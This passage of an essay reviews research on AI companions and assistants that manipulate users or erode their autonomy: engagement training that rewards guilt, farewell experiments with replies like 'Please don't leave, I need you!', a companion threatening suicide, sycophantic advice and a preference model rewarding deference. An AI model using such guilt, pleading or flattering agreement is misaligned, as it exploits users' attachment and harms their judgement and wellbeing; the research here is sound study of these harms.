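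Training a companion for engagement could make it manipulative without anyone intending that. For example, a provider might train it on how many minutes users stay after each reply. A simple reinforcement learning algorithm would then make a reply more likely if the user stayed longer than average after it, and less likely if they left sooner, adjusting the model in proportion to the difference.

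*T* − *b* does not depend on why the user stayed. A reply that gave her a good reason to continue and a reply that made her feel guilty receive the same reinforcement if both kept her for ten minutes. If guilt keeps people for longer, training will favour replies that cause it, even though no engineer asked for this. The process closely matches Klenk's description of indifference, because it selects messages for their effect, regardless of whether they reveal reasons.

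It is less clear that such an agent *aims* at anything. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* discusses a proposed test under which a system aims for an outcome through an action if it could have acted otherwise, can recognise when the outcome happens, predicts that the action will lead to it, and benefits from it. The companion in the example could have replied differently, and longer stays benefit it in the sense that training rewards them. But the training algorithm records how long users stay, and the finished model may be unable to recognise a longer stay or predict that a reply will lead to one. A provider that tests different replies and watches its retention figures can easily meet all four conditions.

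*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) avoids the problem by proposing a definition that does not require intent. Under this definition, an agent manipulates a person only if the person's resulting behaviour benefits the agent, as measured by the objective on which developers trained it. This excludes accidents and covers the manipulation that the objective encourages. The definition may be too broad, as the paper acknowledges. It is also harder for outsiders to apply than for developers, because companies seldom publish exactly what they train their companions to do.

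Some researchers look for signs of intention in a model's written reasoning. *CogManip* (2026) scores 13 language models on 15 manipulation strategies in conversations with simulated users. Its judges read this private reasoning as well as the replies, to identify hidden strategic intentions. A line such as "she will stay if I seem hurt" would be worrying. However, the written reasoning may not be what caused the reply, and a model that never writes such a line may still produce a reply that pressures the user to stay.

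A companion could beg a user to stay even if nobody had rewarded it for keeping users online, because language models learn from human writing, including stories in which lovers beg each other to stay. By Klenk's criterion, such a plea might not be manipulative at first, because no one chose it for its effect. The influence is no longer accidental once the provider discovers that the plea lengthens sessions and keeps it for that reason.

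The term "manipulation" is therefore clearest when it describes how an influence works, whatever the intention behind it. A user who stays up until two in the morning because a companion made her feel guilty has the same experience whether an engineer wrote the message or a model learned to produce it. Intention matters when deciding how much blame the company deserves.

### How a relationship gives an agent leverage

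A plea from a stranger is fairly easy to ignore. An agent that fills a role in someone's life has more to work with, and it can acquire this leverage in four steps:

1. The user tells the agent about their life, including what they fear and what they need.
2. The user becomes attached to the agent.
3. The user comes to feel bound by a norm of the relationship, such as caring for a partner who is upset.
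4. The user's aims and the provider's diverge, and the agent appeals to that norm.

Much of the evidence for these steps comes from *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), an interview study of 16 people from seven countries who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. Ten of the relationships were ongoing. Participants had used companion apps and general assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, and 13 shared excerpts from their chats.

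What users disclose can make them easier to manipulate, because effective influence depends on knowing where someone is vulnerable. Susser and colleagues describe how companies infer vulnerabilities from data. In 2017, for example, an Australian newspaper reported that Facebook could detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. A companion has less need to infer vulnerabilities, because users volunteer them.

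An agent can also encourage disclosure by seeming to confide in the user. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants complained that his family did not understand his autism, his companion claimed that it was autistic too and that its family had hated this. He felt they could relate to each other and thought the $40 he paid was worth it. The social psychologist Jessica Szczuka has found that even ChatGPT sometimes discloses twice as much about itself as users do, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered*.

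Attachment makes it harder to refuse the agent, though it isn't necessarily a problem in itself. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) reports that some users feel closer to their companions than to most people, and quotes Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who says attachment can bring "a sense of security and support". One of Chen and Hiniker's participants worried about going to college single and dying alone with her cats. Her companion reassured her that she would meet people, and added, "you have me". She said this changed how she saw it, from a tool to something more like a person.

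People who are attached to someone usually feel obliged to look after them. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* introduces a paper in which De Freitas treats companions as something users look after as well as become attached to. People can feel this impulse even when they know the machine isn't alive. The journalist Laura Karpas recalls the Tamagotchi in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026). This toy from 1996 contained a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it, and children and adults wanted to care for it even though they knew it wasn't sentient.

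A companion can describe its supposed needs in detail. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion every morning that she loved him. The companion kept asking whether she meant it or was only using him, and she kept swearing that she meant it. Another participant, looking for comfort, mentioned that he was tired of studying. His companion replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately began comforting it, asking what was worrying it.

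This leverage matters when the user wants to sleep, save money or see other people but the provider wants the conversation to continue. When one participant argued with her AI boyfriend, he would block her until she won him back. These arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, and she then had to pay to continue. When another participant visited the city where her human boyfriend lived, her AI companion sent notifications asking why she was with someone else.

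The most extreme case involved a 21-year-old woman whose AI companion had become possessive. When she tried to break up with it, it wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew it was not a real person, but the message has left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

Chen and Hiniker call such tactics relationship-based deceptive patterns. These are social dark patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, pressuring users to serve the product's interests at the expense of their own.

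The study is better evidence of what companions say than of why they say it. Chen and Hiniker write that companions are "designed" to hold onto users, but they interviewed users, not designers. The companion that threatened suicide was a character another user had based on a mentally ill man in a novel. The threat may have reflected that source, although the provider still let it through. The study also can't show how common any of this is, because it drew on sixteen volunteers, some of whom had posted publicly about their relationships.

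Other findings suggest that the four steps do not always work together. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 439 Character.AI users, 108 of whom had stopped using the app by the follow-up survey. People who initially used it more intensively were more likely to continue (odds ratio 1.95). People who had disclosed more about themselves, or had used the app more for companionship, were not more likely to continue. Disclosure by itself therefore did not keep people using the app. The study did not measure whether the agents made appeals, so it cannot show whether disclosure makes an appeal more effective.

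Attachment may keep people in a relationship even if the agent never asks them to stay. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI romance, describes people who were reluctant to delete their companions even though they thought they might need to for their health. According to IBTimes UK, a preprint led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, based on 2,782 Reddit posts and 16 interviews, uses the term "addictive intimacy" for relationships whose emotional rewards also make them hard to leave. Someone who stays because a relationship is rewarding has not necessarily been manipulated.

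### What companions do when users say goodbye

In 2025, De Freitas and his colleagues published the most detailed experiments on this kind of influence. De Freitas told Karpas that they studied goodbyes because a goodbye clearly shows that a user wants to leave. People don't have to say goodbye to software, but 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three datasets contained a goodbye. Users were more likely to say goodbye after longer conversations.

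The team then ran 200 conversations on each of six companion apps, with GPT-4o playing the users. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a preset goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the app's reply. Two people sorted the replies into six manipulative tactics: suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, hinting that they would miss something, claiming that the companion would suffer, pressing for an answer, describing physical restraint, and carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye.

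Across all six apps, 31% of the 1,200 replies were manipulative. The 37% usually reported for all 1,200 leaves out Flourish, which never used a manipulative tactic. Among the other five apps, PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%.

De Freitas and his colleagues take the record of Flourish, a mental health and wellness app, as a sign that manipulative design is avoidable. That record does show that an app can hold these conversations without manipulative tactics, but not that the other companies chose the tactics to retain users, because the apps may differ in other ways, including the language models behind them. On three of the apps, the researchers also talked to randomly chosen popular characters, some of whom may have been designed to be clingy or domineering.

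The apps' replies were real, but no human user took part in this test. It shows what the apps readily produce after a short conversation on a new account. Regular users may encounter these tactics much more or less often.

To find out whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie that ran on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and randomly received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one such exchange from a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows the average results of both experiments.

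| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Messages the user sent afterwards | Seconds the user stayed | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
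| Neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people for longer than the neutral reply did. The headline result, up to 14 times more engagement, is for the number of messages people sent after the hint that they would miss something. The ratio is so large partly because hardly anyone answers a neutral goodbye. The most effective tactic gained three or four messages and less than a minute and a half per person. That is not much for one person on one evening, but it could add up for a company with millions of users.

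Participants also rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint that they would miss something. Anger helped explain why all five tactics drew more messages and more words, but it did not explain the extra time, which suggests that angry people wrote quick retorts and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effects.

These explanations are less certain than the effects. Participants rated their feelings after chatting, so whatever Jessie wrote in the meantime could have influenced their answers. The results for enjoyment held up in another experiment, with 1,160 people. The hint raised curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale after a 15-minute chat, but enjoyment hardly differed from the neutral condition.

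The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people answered a manipulative reply. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely. Some were polite even after Jessie described grabbing them by the arm, and one suggested talking again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". A norm of politeness evidently influenced them, even though they had known Jessie for only 15 minutes.

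The tactics can also harm the company that uses them. After reading the replies about restraint or neglect, people were more inclined to leave the app, criticise it to others and hold the company legally liable. For restraint, the average intention to criticise the app to others rose from 35 to 67. The hint that users would miss something had no significant effect on any of these measures, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that responded only to complaints would therefore have little reason to remove the most effective tactic. However, participants had only read the exchange, and people do not always do what they say they will.

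A newer summary of the research, in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), still reports the share of manipulative farewells as over one third, and says that people who perceive an intention to manipulate are less likely to continue out of curiosity. This fits Susser and colleagues' view that noticing an influence helps people resist it. The angry replies fit that view less well, because the people who sent them wrote more when the pressure was obvious.

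No independent team appears to have repeated the farewell experiments. The experiments also do not test the four steps of leverage, because no participant had talked to the chatbot before. The hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. De Freitas and his colleagues suggest that guilt may have played no part because nobody had time to become attached to Jessie. Chen and Hiniker's interviews make it plausible that guilt matters more after six months, but measuring this would require an experiment with established users.

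### Three requests that might be manipulative

The definitions often agree on crude cases, such as a companion that invents an emergency to sell a subscription, but differ on more ordinary behaviour.

A friend who asks a dinner guest to "stay a little longer" is not manipulating them. The request is open, and the reason behind it is that the host enjoys the guest's company. The guest can weigh that reason against catching the last train.

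A companion app that uses the same words probably doesn't enjoy anyone's company. On the hidden-influence definition, its request is manipulative only if concealing the provider's interest in a longer session counts as hidden influence, and if the provider intended the concealment. On Noggle's account, much depends on how the user understands the request. A user who stays out of pity for the companion has a misplaced emotion, which the provider may have intended, while one who knows that it is software and likes the ritual of being asked has made no mistake.

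Under Klenk's criterion, whether the request is manipulative depends on why the companion made it. If the companion chose those words because they lengthen sessions, the request is manipulative even if this user enjoys it. But if the user had said that she dreads the hour before her partner gets home, and the companion offers to keep her company until then, it has pointed to a reason of her own. Klenk's criterion gives developers something useful to check, although users normally can't see how a provider chose or trained an agent's replies.

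A running coach might tell a client that she is disappointed he has missed three sessions. He had told her how much an upcoming race mattered to him, so her disappointment reminds him of a reason he already has to train. Klenk gives the harsher example of a digital health assistant that looks through a user's purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal."

The user can see that the assistant is trying to shame him, so the message probably isn't manipulation on Susser and colleagues' definition. It can count as manipulation on Noggle's account, provided somebody at the company realised that shame is far too strong a response to one meal. On Klenk's criterion, it is manipulation if the assistant uses shame simply because shame changes what people order, whether or not the user ends up healthier.

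Influence for someone's own good can therefore be manipulative. Susser and colleagues accept this too, and add that a greater benefit may sometimes justify it. A coaching agent seldom needs that justification, because it can instead tell the user that this is the third missed session and ask whether the race still matters. Expressing disappointment would add only the suggestion that the user has let somebody down.

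**A companion pleads within a role-play that the user wrote.** A user might invent a jealous vampire and ask the companion to play him. If the vampire begs the heroine not to leave the castle, he is manipulating her but not the user, who wrote the premise, knows the plea is fiction and can enjoy being frightened by it.

The plea works differently when the user herself wants to stop. If she types that she has to go to bed and the vampire blocks the door, the message is now a response to a decision in her own life. Many users don't make clear whether they are leaving the scene or the app, so an agent that is unsure can briefly step out of character and ask. According to *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some users reported that bots kept restraining the user's character after the user had tried to stop, so they had to edit the bots' messages themselves.

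Martin, a married Danish man in his fifties, met a character called Quinn on the role-play site Perchance. He had no romantic intention at first and thought of the role-play as an interactive action story, according to Antena 3's *„Tremuram, plângeam, respiram greu”*, which retells a report in The Guardian. He later fell in love with Quinn. When he tried to end the relationship, according to IBTimes UK, Quinn pleaded with him to "Keep me anyway", and when he asked whether staying was healthy, it dismissed the question with an obscenity.

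Martin knew that a program had generated the words, but part of him felt that someone he loved was begging him to stay. Nothing about the plea was hidden from him, and it worked on a feeling that he recognised but could not switch off. This is a serious problem for any definition of manipulation that requires concealment. His request to start the story could not count as permission for the plea, because he had asked for an adventure and was now asking to leave.

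### Manipulation and other failures of conduct

A shopping site that falsely announces "only two left" manipulates its customers, but few of them thought the site was on their side. An agent that manipulates someone while acting as their friend or advisor also breaks the norms of that role. A friend owes goodwill and candour, and an agent that pretends to need someone to stop them leaving shows neither. An advisor owes undivided loyalty, and breaches it by using whatever tactics work to steer a client towards a purchase that pays the provider.

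Manipulation of this kind also depends on the user behaving well. The woman who kept swearing that she loved her companion was reassuring it, as a considerate partner would reassure someone insecure. The questions would have affected her less if she had cared less about being a good partner. They relied on a norm that protects vulnerable people, though as far as anyone knows the companion was not vulnerable.

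The agent's conduct is bad even when the manipulation fails. Most people who answered Jessie repeated that they were leaving, so the tactic hardly changed their plans. They could still object that a polite goodbye should not have led to an argument.

Influence that the user has arranged may be an exception. A smoker might ask an agent to make him feel guilty every time he mentions buying cigarettes, because he knows that guilt works better on him than statistics. The agent then exploits a weakness at his request and for his own purpose. Some would deny that this is manipulation. Even if it is, it fits his history with the agent and is hard to call a failure of conduct, as long as he can cancel the arrangement whenever he likes.

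Many failures of conduct involve no manipulation. The agent that explained a painkiller to a nurse as if she were a child was not trying to influence her decisions. The companion that asked a widow how her husband was doing was not trying to exploit her grief. The possessive companion in Chen and Hiniker's study merely insulted his user when he told her that she looked like an idiot. He was also trying to control what she did when he objected to the dress she planned to wear to a party and told her to change.

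Some bad treatment even works against the provider's interests. Another participant's companion kept turning every subject to sex after she objected, which seems as likely to have driven her away as to have kept her.

Developers need to distinguish manipulation from tactlessness because the remedies differ. Better memory and more tact would help the widow and the nurse, but would do little about manipulation and could make it harder to notice. In the farewell experiment, the reply that kept people talking longest was a courteous one, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." A developer who removed only the rude replies would leave it in place.

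## Dependence, deference and the loss of autonomy

An agent can reduce a person's autonomy without manipulating or pressuring them. Someone who asks an honest, well-informed agent about every decision may find after a year that she struggles to make one alone, even if the advice was good. Whether she has lost anything important depends on what autonomy involves.

### Three senses of autonomy

Autonomy is a person's ability to form, examine and act on their own goals and judgements. In one sense, people are autonomous when they act on desires they would endorse on reflection. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the example of an addict who takes a drug while wishing he did not want it. The addict is not autonomous in this sense, even though he does what he wants.

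*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI assistants. It defines a person's values as lasting principles that guide judgement across many situations, rather than passing preferences. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. Talking to an assistant might pressure her, without her realising it, into putting economic needs above the environment, against her own values. Or she might keep her view but have the assistant draft a public comment that fails to express it, in which case her action, though not her judgement, would depart from her values.

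Autonomy can also mean being able to judge well, which includes weighing reasons and telling good advice from bad. Sharma and colleagues deliberately leave most of this out, because their definition of disempowerment concerns what happens to a person rather than what she can do. On their view, people who gave up navigating by the stars for GPS lost a skill but were not disempowered, because losing a skill matters only if people need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Working out what a partner's silence means is plausibly such a skill.

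A third sense, which feminist philosophers call relational autonomy, concerns the relationships that support the other two. Children learn to judge partly because adults take their opinions seriously, and adults often discover a mistake because a friend objects. On this view, depending on others is compatible with autonomy if they help a person think and leave her free to disagree. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* similarly calls for users to keep meaningful control over how deep and intense their interactions with agents become.

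### Always available, always agreeing, always deciding

An agent can weaken the relationships that support a person's judgement by being easier to ask than friends or family. Suppose a man gets a job offer on Wednesday. Without an agent, he might wait until Sunday to discuss it with his sister, and think it over himself in the meantime. If an agent gives him a sensible answer within seconds, he may neither talk to her about it nor think it through himself.

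An agent that always agrees interferes with reflection. To find out whether they would endorse a desire, people have to consider reasons against it, and most are not good at coming up with those themselves. If the agent approves of a user's plan to take a job one day and his plan to refuse it the next, he may feel that he has examined both options without having considered the reasons against either.

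An agent that always decides for people can make them worse at deciding, because people improve their judgement by making decisions and seeing how they turn out. If someone takes a job because the agent told them to, and it goes badly, they learn more about the agent's judgement than about their own.

None of this requires deception or pressure, and the same features can also support autonomy. An agent that is available at three in the morning may help someone think when nobody else is awake. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested 3,793 British and American adults on four scenarios designed to trigger well-known biases, including the sunk cost effect, the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already spent on it. Some participants had no AI help, while others could click for advice, saw it automatically, or saw advice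 that encouraged them to reflect. AI help reduced bias in some cases, depending on the design and the bias. This shows that people can decide better with help, but not that they would judge better once it was gone.

Even an agent meant to encourage reflection can change what people want. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Soh and colleagues in which students, and later a national online sample, spent four days on exercises about their careers. Some did the exercises by talking to a GPT-4o agent, and others wrote in an online journal. Those who talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. Measuring commitment cannot show whether they recognised weaknesses in plans they had never properly examined, which would be a gain in autonomy, or lost confidence in plans that suited them, which would probably be a loss.

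### Reliance, overreliance and harm

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three things that discussions of AI companions often conflate. One is emotional reliance, which means turning to an agent for emotional support or help managing feelings. They do not consider this a problem in itself, even when it involves attachment or affection.

Reliance becomes emotional overreliance when it grows more intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy. Overreliance is easier to identify in studies of AI-assisted decisions, where researchers can say that someone relied too much if they accepted a wrong answer from the system. There is no correct amount of comfort, so Nguyen and colleagues look at the form that reliance takes, such as whether a user lets the agent settle important questions.

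Relational harm is a bad effect that arises in or through a user's relationship with the agent. If a user is grieving when she opens the app and the agent's reply deepens her grief, the added grief is relational harm, but the grief she already had is not.

People can use an agent regularly without relying on it too much, and they can rely on it too much without being harmed. A widower may enjoy telling an agent about his day every evening and still make his own decisions. A woman may let an agent decide whom she sees and, by luck, get excellent decisions. Harm can also occur without overreliance, as when someone tries a companion app for ten minutes and is upset by an insult.

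### What 114 donated conversations contain

Nguyen and colleagues searched the donated chat histories for 14 behaviours linked to overreliance and 35 kinds of relational harm, to measure how often each appeared. They excluded 41 histories that consisted only of role-played stories, because a character's declaration of love is weak evidence of how its author feels. This left 114 conversations from 110 users. Three to five people labelled each conversation, and a label counted only if a majority agreed on it.

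Behaviours linked to overreliance appeared in 72 of the 114 conversations (63.2%), but in only 1,243 of the 12,726 user messages (9.8%). Five conversations accounted for about 61% of those 1,243 messages. The median among the 72 conversations was four such messages.

The 63.2% also covers behaviours that differ greatly in seriousness, as this selection shows.

| Behaviour | Conversations (of 114) |
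|---|---|
| Treating the agent as a genuine companion | 58 |
| Sharing one's private life | 35 |
| Trusting the agent's personal advice | 22 |
| Depending on the agent for emotional support | 16 |
| Letting the agent settle emotional questions | 13 |
| Saying that one no longer needs to talk to others | 5 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 |

The most common behaviour includes treating the agent as though it had experiences of its own. One user asked for a story about its "life as a spy", which could be play. Nguyen and colleagues recognise that this behaviour means little by itself but may be informative alongside others, such as deference or distress. Users let the agent settle emotional questions in 13 conversations, about one in nine, which better indicates how often autonomy may be at stake in this sample.

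The readers found relational harm in 12 conversations (10.5%). Negative emotions were the most common kind. The readers recorded loss of autonomy as a harm only twice, in separate conversations.

Some of the harms are easy to recognise. When a man told Replika that his wife of 20 years had been unfaithful, it asked for his name, and he replied that he was heartbroken and felt it was not listening. Others are more debatable. One woman felt bad after a conversation with her agent made her realise she should not have mocked her boyfriend's interests. Nguyen and colleagues list this among the negative emotions, but a candid friend might have caused the same discomfort and helped her.

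The link between overreliance and harm also partly reflects how the study defines its categories. It counts emotional dependence on the agent as a behaviour and dependency as a harm. The two appeared together 11 times, as one would expect from such similar definitions. It would be more informative to find that people who defer to an agent later suffer a clearly different harm, such as making a decision they regret. The study cannot establish this because many of the histories cover too short a time.

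Donated transcripts have other limits. People willing to share intimate chats may differ from those who are not, and all the donors were English-speaking adults. Transcripts also leave out anything users did not tell the agent. If a user stopped asking her sister for advice, or left her husband because of something the agent wrote, researchers would know only if she mentioned it in the chat. The counts therefore do not estimate how many users rely too much on agents or put an upper limit on how many are harmed.

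### How readily people follow personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of what people do after an agent advises them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Participants chose to answer questions about their health, career or relationships. Most then discussed a personal issue with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group discussed hobbies with it. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later and reported what they had done.

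Of those who discussed a personal issue with the agent, 75.6% followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who discussed hobbies and also received advice. People were therefore 16 percentage points more likely to follow personal advice than suggestions about how to spend their free time.

The researchers also varied the instructions they gave the agent. Giving it access to personal details, such as participants' questionnaire answers, raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Telling the agent to give more actionable or more cautious advice made no reliable difference. Luettgau and colleagues think the effect of personal details could be larger outside the trial, because commercial agents may store far more information about their users.

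Following the advice brought no more lasting benefit than chatting about hobbies. Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a personal issue felt slightly worse than the control group, by 0.09 on the trial's combined well-being score. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Depression or anxiety symptoms worsened meaningfully in about 6 to 8% of participants in each group, with no sign that personal advice made this more likely.

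Luettgau and colleagues are concerned that people did not become more cautious when more was at stake. Even among those who described their problem as very serious, 62% followed the advice. But people can follow advice without deferring to it. Someone who sees a doctor after hearing a good reason to has used her own judgement. To find out whether participants were too trusting, the researchers would have had to give some of them bad advice. For good ethical reasons, they instead filtered out potentially harmful replies, which made up 0.09% of everything the model wrote.

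*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues that comes closer to testing deference. They varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice, and people seldom adopted the advice when the justification was bad. This suggests people assess the reasons an agent gives them, at least when the reasons are obviously weak. People may have more trouble recognizing a weak reason that sounds good, especially if it supports what they already wanted to do.

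Participants reported their own well-being and whether they had followed the advice, and they may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The trial also involved only one conversation with one model, so it shows how readily people act on an agent's suggestions, but not how repeated conversations affect their judgement.

### Advice that always takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agreement affects people in conflict with someone else. They first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that every one of these posters had behaved badly, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

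The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read one reply, which either supported or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a model that was either sycophantic or critical. All participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much average ratings after sycophantic replies differed from those after critical ones.

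| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply warm or neutral in tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply supposedly from AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, presumably because they already knew the other person and had views about what had happened, but a change of half a point out of seven after one short conversation is still noticeable. Participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had received critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

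People who knew the reply came from an AI trusted it less than an identical reply supposedly written by a person, but it influenced them just as much. A neutral tone did not reduce its influence either. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect by giving people less to consider.

People also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones, and in two of the experiments they were 13% more likely to say they would return to the sycophantic model. Some described it as objective or honest. People often seek advice to check their own view of a situation, so an advisor that seems impartial while taking their side is particularly bad for their judgement.

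Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval, so the experiments had no neutral condition. Part of each difference may therefore come from criticism making people more doubtful and apologetic, rather than agreement making them more certain. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was at fault. The researchers deliberately prompted people to recall ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, according to an earlier preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some participants who felt more in the right may well have been correct.

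The results are strong evidence that an agent's agreement or disapproval can change how people judge their own conduct. The evidence that agreement makes their judgment worse is strongest for the imagined quarrels, where their judgments could at least be compared with a crowd's verdict.

### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for threats to autonomy in the ordinary use of a commercial assistant, Claude. They studied 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read and rate the conversations, and they themselves worked with statistics and summaries of groups of similar conversations.

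The models rated each conversation for its *potential* to distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements with the assistant's, or take over decisions that depend on her values. Sharma and colleagues measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what a user's values are. Anthropic's summary of the research gives the example of an assistant that tells a user to put self-protection above communication. That advice may displace her own values, but it may also match what she already believes.

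Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, severe distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software work made up about 40% of conversations, so the overall average understates the rate in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

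In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to someone they were attracted to. The assistant wrote complete messages, with emojis, and gave instructions such as waiting three or four hours before sending them. Some of these conversations ran to more than 100 exchanges, and users seemed to send the messages almost unchanged. In other conversations, the assistant labelled people "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's account of them.

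Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message the assistant had written. Some users said "it wasn't me" about messages they had sent. The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations and had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. These rates are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice often do not return to tell the assistant.

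In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this could reflect a change in which users gave feedback. The approval ratings raise the same problem as the experiments on sycophancy. The researchers also tested a model that predicts which replies people prefer. It sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher, even though developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Using such a model to train an assistant could therefore reward deference.

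The rates warrant caution. Anthropic was studying its own product and used its own model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the main rater. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels, and one level separates moderate from severe. The researchers also rated each conversation separately, so they may have missed users who came to depend on the assistant over many conversations.

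### Three months of questions about a partner

Suppose that Ruth, who lives with her boyfriend Owen, talks to an agent about him every evening for three months.

| Weeks | What Ruth writes | What she does next | How she uses the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Owen was silent all through dinner, and it upset her | Calms down and asks him about it the next day | Support |
| 4–6 | Which of two ways of raising the subject of money is kinder? | Uses half of the suggestion and rewrites the rest | Advice |
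| 7–9 | Is Owen selfish, or is she overthinking it? | Adopts the agent's answer as her own view | Deference about what to think |
| 10–13 | What should she write back, and should she leave him? | Sends the agent's text unchanged and waits to hear whether to leave | Deference about what to do |

Support becomes deference in week 7, when Ruth starts asking the agent what to make of Owen before she has considered it herself. In week 5 she could reject half of a suggestion because she had her own idea of how she wanted to sound, but by week 8 she has no view of her own to compare the agent's answer with. She talks to the agent equally often throughout, so frequency of use does not show this change.

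Nguyen and colleagues would probably call this change deference, since one of their examples is letting an agent decide whether a worry about a relationship is "overthinking". Sharma and colleagues' scale might understate it, because they rate handing over decisions as severe when a user does it often and across different areas of life, and Ruth asks only about Owen. If she starts a new chat every evening, each conversation may look mild on its own.

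The agent can cause harm without giving any terrible replies. Suppose it tells Ruth in week 7 that Owen is being selfish, which is a fair reading of the only side it has heard. If the agent remembers this judgement, it may treat Owen's selfishness as fact in week 11. Ruth may then take this consistency as confirmation, although the agent is only repeating its earlier guess.

It is still unclear whether Ruth has been harmed. Owen may be treating her badly, and the evening conversations may have given her the courage to see it. She would be harmed if a picture of Owen drawn from her worst evenings led her to leave him when she would otherwise have wanted to stay. But her competence may have suffered in either case. If the agent is unavailable one evening and she can't tell whether she is angry with Owen, she has lost an ability she had in week 1.

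Week 7 is also when the agent could most easily have behaved differently. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that when users repeatedly defer, an agent should ask for their own judgement before recommending anything, or present several possibilities. The agent could have asked Ruth what she thought Owen's behaviour meant, offered a less damning explanation as well, and pointed out that Owen was the person to ask. Refusing to discuss him would have been worse, because she had good reason to want help.

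### May adults choose to depend on an agent?

Ruth might reply that this is her own business. Adults let doctors choose their treatment, and some rely on a husband or sister for every important decision. A woman who hates thinking about money may hand her finances to her sister and, on reflection, fully endorse the arrangement. If so, she is as autonomous, in the first sense of autonomy, as someone who manages her own money.

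Some researchers who worry about dependence support this objection. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not a problem in itself and that adults sometimes choose to give up authority in a relationship. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that calling a pattern overreliance can carry unstated assumptions about how people ought to find support. This matters most for people with few alternatives, because advice to confide in friends instead is little help to an isolated person who has none.

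The comparison with doctors helps Ruth less than it seems to. Sharma and colleagues use doctors as an example of people with great potential to disempower others, since doctors control access to medicines and shape how patients understand their own bodies. The medical profession has responded with ethical training and with principles that require doctors to respect patients' choices and serve their interests. Patients can reasonably defer to doctors partly because of these protections, and Ruth cannot assume that comparable ones apply to her agent.

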